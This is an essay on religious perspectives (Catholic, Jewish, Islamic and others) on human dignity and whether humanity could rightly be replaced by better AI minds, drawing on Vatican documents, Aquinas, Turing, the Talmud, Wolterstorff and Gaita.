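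The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note by its departments for doctrine and for culture, compares AI with human intelligence. Computer scientists usually call a machine intelligent if it can do things that require intelligence when people do them. The Vatican objects that human intelligence belongs to the whole person, body included, and that people gain wisdom from experiences such as an illness, a reconciliation or a sunset. It therefore regards AI as a product of human intelligence rather than an artificial form of it.

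The Vatican says that people have dignity because God created them in his image, and that an unborn child, an unconscious patient and a suffering old man all have it in full. It rejects measuring people's worth by their intelligence and intelligence by performance, which would imply that a machine that performs better is worth more. On this view, outperforming people would not entitle a machine to replace them.

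In the note, the Vatican also says that only human beings are moral agents, who decide freely and answer for the consequences, and that AI cannot feel empathy and is "a tool, not a person". Some of these claims may apply only to present systems, since the Vatican says that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment. Others seem meant to hold however good AI becomes. The Vatican quotes the Book of Wisdom, which says that a craftsman is better than the idols he makes because he has life and they do not. It concludes that treating AI as a being greater than ourselves would be idolatry, and that we would really be worshipping humanity. A believer could make the same complaint about Faggella's worthy successor.

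Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), is about AI. It contrasts transhumanism and posthumanism with a Christian idea of becoming "more than human" through grace. That autumn he spoke about AI again at a meeting the Pontifical Academy for Life organised with the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, according to Letters from Leo's *Machines Are Tools, Not Persons*. Arab News' *Pope warns AI agents are ‘tools, not persons’* reports that he said AI systems have no body, feel neither joy nor pain, and do not know "from within" what love or work means. He also opposed giving them legal personhood, because this could obscure the responsibility of the people who make them. That argument doesn't depend on whether machines feel anything, since someone who thought they were conscious could still want their makers to pay for the damage they cause.

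Leo would not take comfort in the idea that the human spirit will live on in machines that learned from our writing. In a social media post quoted in Global News' *AI content ‘lacks the spark’ of human-made art, Pope Leo says*, he wrote of an "ontological difference" between art and what a machine generates by statistical calculation from millions of images that other people created. But human artists also learn from other people's pictures. They may differ from today's image generators because they have something of their own to express, and the machines in the thought experiment would have that too.

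The International Theological Commission's *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026) deals with replacement more directly. The Commission, a group of theologians that advises the Vatican, accepts that the desire to surpass oneself is part of human nature. It distinguishes a good way of doing so, through openness to God, from a bad way that involves "the replacement or suppression of the human". It criticises posthumanists for doubting that any human form deserves to be preserved.

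### Who bears the image?

In the first chapter of Genesis, God creates human beings in his image and tells them to fill the earth and rule over the other animals. The chapter does not explain what it means to be made in God's image. Theologians have proposed three main answers, and each has different implications for machines.

| What the image consists in | Does a permanently unconscious person bear it? | Could a conscious machine bear it? |
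|---|---|---|
| Reason and free will | Yes, if belonging to a rational kind is enough | Yes, if it could reason and choose freely |
| A relationship to which God calls people | Yes, because God calls them too | Only if God called it |
| The task of caring for the earth on God's behalf | Yes, as a member of the species God appointed | Only if God appointed it |

The Vatican draws on all three answers in its note. But if the image consists in reason, it gives humans little protection against a better successor. The medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, who thought it does, accepted that angels bear God's image more fully than we do because their minds are more perfect. Machines that were wiser than humans might bear it more fully too. The other two answers protect humans better, since a machine can't appoint itself to a task that God has given to someone else. However, they make the status of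 machines depend on what God decides, which is hard to find out.

Alan Turing thought a believer should leave open whether God would give a machine a soul. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he considered the objection that machines can't think because God has given immortal souls only to human beings. He replied that this seems to limit God's power, since God could surely give a soul to an elephant if its brain were suitable. People who built thinking machines would no more usurp God's role than parents do, since both would be "providing mansions for the souls that He creates". Turing had little patience with theological arguments, but a believer could accept this one. If God did give machines souls, they would be our fellow creatures, but that would not show that we should disappear to make room for them.

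### People who are never born

After the flood in Genesis, God tells Noah's family that anyone who sheds human blood must have his own blood shed, because God made human beings in his image. The contented last generation sheds nobody's blood, but in the next verse God tells the family to "be fruitful and multiply". Some rabbis in the Talmud, the main collection of early rabbinic debate, read the two verses together. Ben Azzai, who lived in the second century, says that a man who does not try to have children is like someone who sheds blood and diminishes the divine image.

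The other rabbis pointed out that Ben Azzai had no children himself. He answered that his soul was in love with the Torah, and that other people could keep the world going. This excuse, like Sidgwick's for the single celibate, fails if nobody else is having children. The school of Hillel held that a man has fulfilled the duty to have children once he has a son and a daughter, which is about as many as a couple needs to replace itself. So the commandment is closer in this respect to Frick's argument for sustaining humanity than to the total view.

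A commandment can apply to the last generation without giving any rights to people who will never exist. Finneron-Burns's point that such people cannot object does not matter if the duty is owed to God. The commandment helps less if a virus makes everyone infertile, because then nobody disobeys it. A believer would then have to say that an empty planet was contrary to God's purpose. Isaiah, for example, says that God formed the earth "to be inhabited".

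It isn't clear whether anyone can frustrate God's purposes. The International Theological Commission says that God willed and loved each human being before forming them in the womb. If what God wills always happens, then everyone he wills is born, and if humanity ends in 2200, he never willed anyone to be born after that. If people can frustrate his will, the last generation might be preventing people whom God wanted from existing, but so might a couple who stopped at two children.

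Believers can also explain the loss by appealing to God's grief. On the person-affecting view, humanity's absence is a loss only if someone is left to suffer it, and God would be. If he loves humanity, he might grieve for it, as he grieves in Genesis over human wickedness before the flood. An atheist who holds the person-affecting view has no similar explanation. Aquinas and many other theologians could not use this one either, because they think that God is perfectly happy and that nothing can harm him.

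### The covenant with Noah

Genesis also contains a story about whether to replace humanity. God regrets having made human beings and resolves to wipe them out, but he saves one family rather than making a better species. After the flood he promises never again to destroy every living creature, even though the human heart is inclined to evil from youth, and he makes a covenant with Noah, Noah's descendants and all the animals that no flood will destroy the earth again. Shiller treats our flaws as a reason to replace us with better creatures, but in Genesis God keeps humanity despite knowing its flaws.

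God's covenant with Noah doesn't guarantee that humanity will survive. God promises not to send another such flood, but humans could still destroy themselves. And not all religious texts treat humans as irreplaceable. The Qur'an warns more than once that God could remove people and bring "a new creation" in their place if he wished. A Muslim could therefore accept that a new creation might be good, but object to replacement by AI because the decision belongs to God.

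### A place below the angels

People who believe in angels think there are better minds than ours, yet few have concluded that humans are redundant. Aquinas gives a reason in the *Summa Theologiae* (I.47.1). He argues that God made the world to share his goodness and have creatures represent it. No single creature could represent it adequately, so God made many kinds, each supplying something the others lack. In his earlier commentary on Peter Lombard's *Sentences*, Aquinas says that an angel is better than a stone, but that a universe with angels and other things is better than one with angels alone.

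This resembles the demiurge's reason for making mortal creatures in the *Timaeus*, and like other appeals to variety, it favours having machines alongside humans. Aquinas adds that variety matters because each kind shows something of God that the others do not. To use this against replacement, a believer has to say what humans show that conscious machines could not. Christians can answer that God became a human being and so, as the Vatican puts it, raised human flesh to "a sublime dignity". No improvement in a machine could make it the kind of creature that God became. This reason has no secular equivalent, and Jews and Muslims reject it.

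The philosopher Robert Adams offers a different defence of imperfect creatures in *Must God Create the Best?* (1972). God could presumably have made creatures happier and more virtuous than we are. Adams argues that God did not wrong us by making us instead, as long as our lives are good on the whole, because we would not have existed in the better world. Choosing us does not show a defect in God's character either, since it may show grace, which Adams understands as a love that does not depend on the merits of the one loved.

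If God could reasonably create humans when he might have created something better, perhaps we can reasonably have human children when we could build better minds. But Shiller's argument depends on a shortage of land and energy that God does not face, since creating humans used up nothing he needed for angels.

### Loved because valuable, or valuable because loved?

In *Justice: Rights and Wrongs* (2008), the philosopher Nicholas Wolterstorff argues that neither secular accounts of human dignity nor the image of God is enough by itself to justify human rights. Secular accounts usually base people's worth on a capacity such as reason, but newborns and people with advanced dementia lack it. He thinks the image of God has the same problem if it means having abilities like God's. He therefore bases human rights on God's love. If God loves every human equally and permanently, that love gives each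 person a worth that no injury or illness can take away.

Wolterstorff distinguishes being attached to something from being attracted to it because it is excellent. A child attached to a worn-out toy rabbit will not give it up for a better one, and may not think it better than other rabbits. If God loves us in this way, the arrival of better minds need not make him love us less. Vlastos found this kind of love missing from Plato's account, and it is the strongest religious reason for thinking that no successor could take our place.

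But love does not always confer worth on its object. If a dictator is devoted to his car, other people do not have to respect it. Wolterstorff can reply that God's love is different because God is supremely good. In that case God's own goodness cannot come from being loved by someone else, so even a believer in conferred worth must accept that at least one thing is good without anybody having made it so.

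In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. We can ask the same about humanity. If God loves human beings because they are valuable, they would apparently be valuable even if nobody loved them. An atheist could then value them for the same qualities, and machines might have more of those qualities. If human beings are valuable only because God loves them, God had no reason to love them more than other animals.

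The second possibility, that God's love does not depend on our qualities, usually embarrasses believers because it makes morality seem arbitrary. It does help the case against replacement, because such a love cannot be transferred to whoever has better qualities. But we also cannot rule out that God loves the machines just as much, in which case ending their civilisation to bring humans back would destroy something he loved.

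Adams tries to avoid this choice in *Finite and Infinite Goods* (1999). He gives God the role Plato gave the Form of the Good, as the standard of goodness. Other things are excellent insofar as they resemble God in a way that could give him a reason to love them. This last condition rules out poor resemblances, such as that of a tyrant, whose power is a caricature of God's. On this account, God neither decides what is excellent, since he does not choose his own nature, nor consults a standard outside himself.

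A sceptic can ask whether mercy is good because God is merciful, or whether God is good partly because he is merciful. Someone who finds the second answer more natural can keep mercy as a standard without appealing to God. Adams's account also allows some creatures to be more like God than others, so machines that were wiser and more loving than we are would be more excellent. Adams would need his earlier argument about grace, or something like Wolterstorff's appeal to attachment, to explain why they should not replace us.

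### Does sacredness need religion?

Michael Perry, a legal scholar, argues in *The Idea of Human Rights* (1998) that secular defenders of human dignity rely on a religious belief they no longer hold. His argument has four steps.

1. The idea of human rights presupposes that every human being is sacred, and that there are therefore things nobody may do to anyone.
2. To be sacred in this sense is to be so whether or not anyone thinks so.
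3. This makes sense only if the world is ultimately meaningful in a way that answers our deepest longings.
4. To believe that the world is meaningful in this way is to hold a religious view.

Perry thinks this argument still applies to Dworkin. Dworkin shows that atheists treat human life as sacred, but Perry asks how it could really be sacred if the universe is a process with no ultimate meaning.

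Perry uses "religious" very broadly, and his sense of the word does not require belief in God. A Platonist who thought goodness was a basic part of reality might meet his third condition without believing in a creator. That view would be religious in Perry's sense but still a secular ground. The third step is also doubtful. A child's agony is bad even if the universe has no ultimate meaning, and it is unclear why a person's worth should need more support than the badness of pain does.

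The political theorist Ari Kohen examines this dispute in *The Problem of Secular Sacredness* (2006). He takes Perry's challenge to Dworkin seriously, but does not accept that human rights need a religious foundation. In a later book, *In Defense of Human Rights* (2007), he appeals to the agreement about dignity that people of many religions and none reached in drafting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948. Brazil's delegation proposed adding that God had created human beings in his image, but the final text does not mention God and states that human beings are born free and equal in dignity and rights.

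Agreement of this kind may be enough for human rights, which protect people from one another, but it does little to explain why extinction would be a loss. A declaration about how to treat everyone who is born does not address whether anyone should be born, and the last generation could respect every article. Perry's argument that human beings are sacred only in a meaningful universe has the same limitation, even if he is right, because it concerns what we may do to people who exist.

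The Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita thinks secular language is weaker than religious language but may refer to the same thing. In *A Common Humanity* (1999), he recalls working as a young man on a psychiatric ward where the patients had been ill for so long that they seemed to have lost everything that gives life meaning. He admired the few psychiatrists who spoke of the patients' dignity. Then a nun visited who treated the patients as her equals without any sign of effort, and from the way she talked and moved he saw that even these psychiatrists had been condescending.

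Gaita admits that phrases like "inestimably precious" lack the power of the word "sacred", and that the nun might have called the patients God's children. But he does not think he has to share her beliefs to trust what her love showed him. Perry could reply that the nun was acting on a religious belief, and that Gaita keeps the conclusion that the patients are precious while discarding the belief that supports it. Gaita answers that love like hers is how we come to understand that people are precious, so it does not need a theory to support it.

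The nun's example is a reason not to treat the patients as inferior to anyone, including a healthier or cleverer being. It has less bearing on humanity's future, because she showed that the patients were precious by how she behaved towards them, and nobody can behave that way towards people who will never be conceived. Someone moved by her example might still want there to be people who could love and be loved in this way. But that is a wish for something good to continue, as in Frick's argument, and machines might be able to fulfil it.

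### Reasons for people who do not care

A commandment from God would apply even to people who had stopped caring about humanity, whereas attachment and loyalty cannot give such people a reason to regret humanity's end. Some secular grounds share this advantage. If the total view is true, or if Frick is right that humanity has final value, a contented last generation has a reason to want humanity to continue even if it doesn't care.

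The claim that God forbids extinction can apply to atheists, but it will not persuade them. Believers can instead appeal to something that others also accept. The Vatican does this when it describes human rights as a point on which people with different beliefs can agree, although it bases those rights on the image of God. The Platonist has a similar difficulty persuading people who hold the person-affecting view.

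The religious case against replacement also depends on three claims besides God's existence. God must care about human beings in particular, want them to go on living on Earth and not only with him after death, and not want machines to take over from them, even if he cares about the machines too. Suppose someone is 80% confident that God exists, and 80% confident of each further claim if the previous ones are true. Their confidence in all four should be 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Believers may be more confident, especially if they think God has revealed the answer, but someone can believe firmly in God and still be unsure what he wants for the distant future.

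Cohen's conservatism assumes much less than Wolterstorff's account, but it also gives less protection, because a sufficiently good replacement could outweigh our reason to keep what we have. Wolterstorff's account comes closer to guaranteeing our worth, but it depends on a religious belief that many people do not share.

### Faiths that look forward to the end

Religious belief does not always make the end of humanity on Earth seem like a loss. In *On the Good of Marriage*, written around 401, Augustine, one of the most influential Christian theologians, considers the objection that the human race would die out if everyone gave up sex. He answers that he wishes everyone would, provided they did it out of love and sincere faith, because that would fill the City of God and bring the end of the world sooner.

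The Shakers, a Protestant sect that began in eighteenth-century England, required all members to be celibate. They relied on converts and adopted children, and only a handful are left. Many other believers have children but expect the world to end soon. In a 2022 survey by the Pew Research Center, 39% of American adults said that humanity was living in the end times. Muslims also expect a last day, when God will raise the dead and judge them.

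These believers, however, think that people will go on living in another form, so there will be no lasting absence of humans to regret. This can make the end of life on Earth seem less serious to them than to an atheist, but it could also seem more serious if every new person has a chance of eternal happiness. Ordinary addition doesn't help decide between these views. If ten generations enjoy infinite happiness, adding an eleventh leaves the total infinite, even though billions more people would be in heaven.

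In some Hindu and Buddhist traditions, worlds form and dissolve over immense periods, and their inhabitants are reborn elsewhere. The end of one world is therefore neither final nor unusual. Many Buddhists hope that every being will eventually escape the cycle of rebirth. An empty planet would be good if all its inhabitants had reached nirvana, but not if they had died and been reborn somewhere worse.

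Another story in the Talmud comes closer to Benatar's view. The schools of Hillel and Shammai argued for two and a half years about whether it would have been better if God had never created human beings. They finally voted that it would. But they did not conclude that humanity should end. They said that since human beings do exist, each person should examine what he has done.
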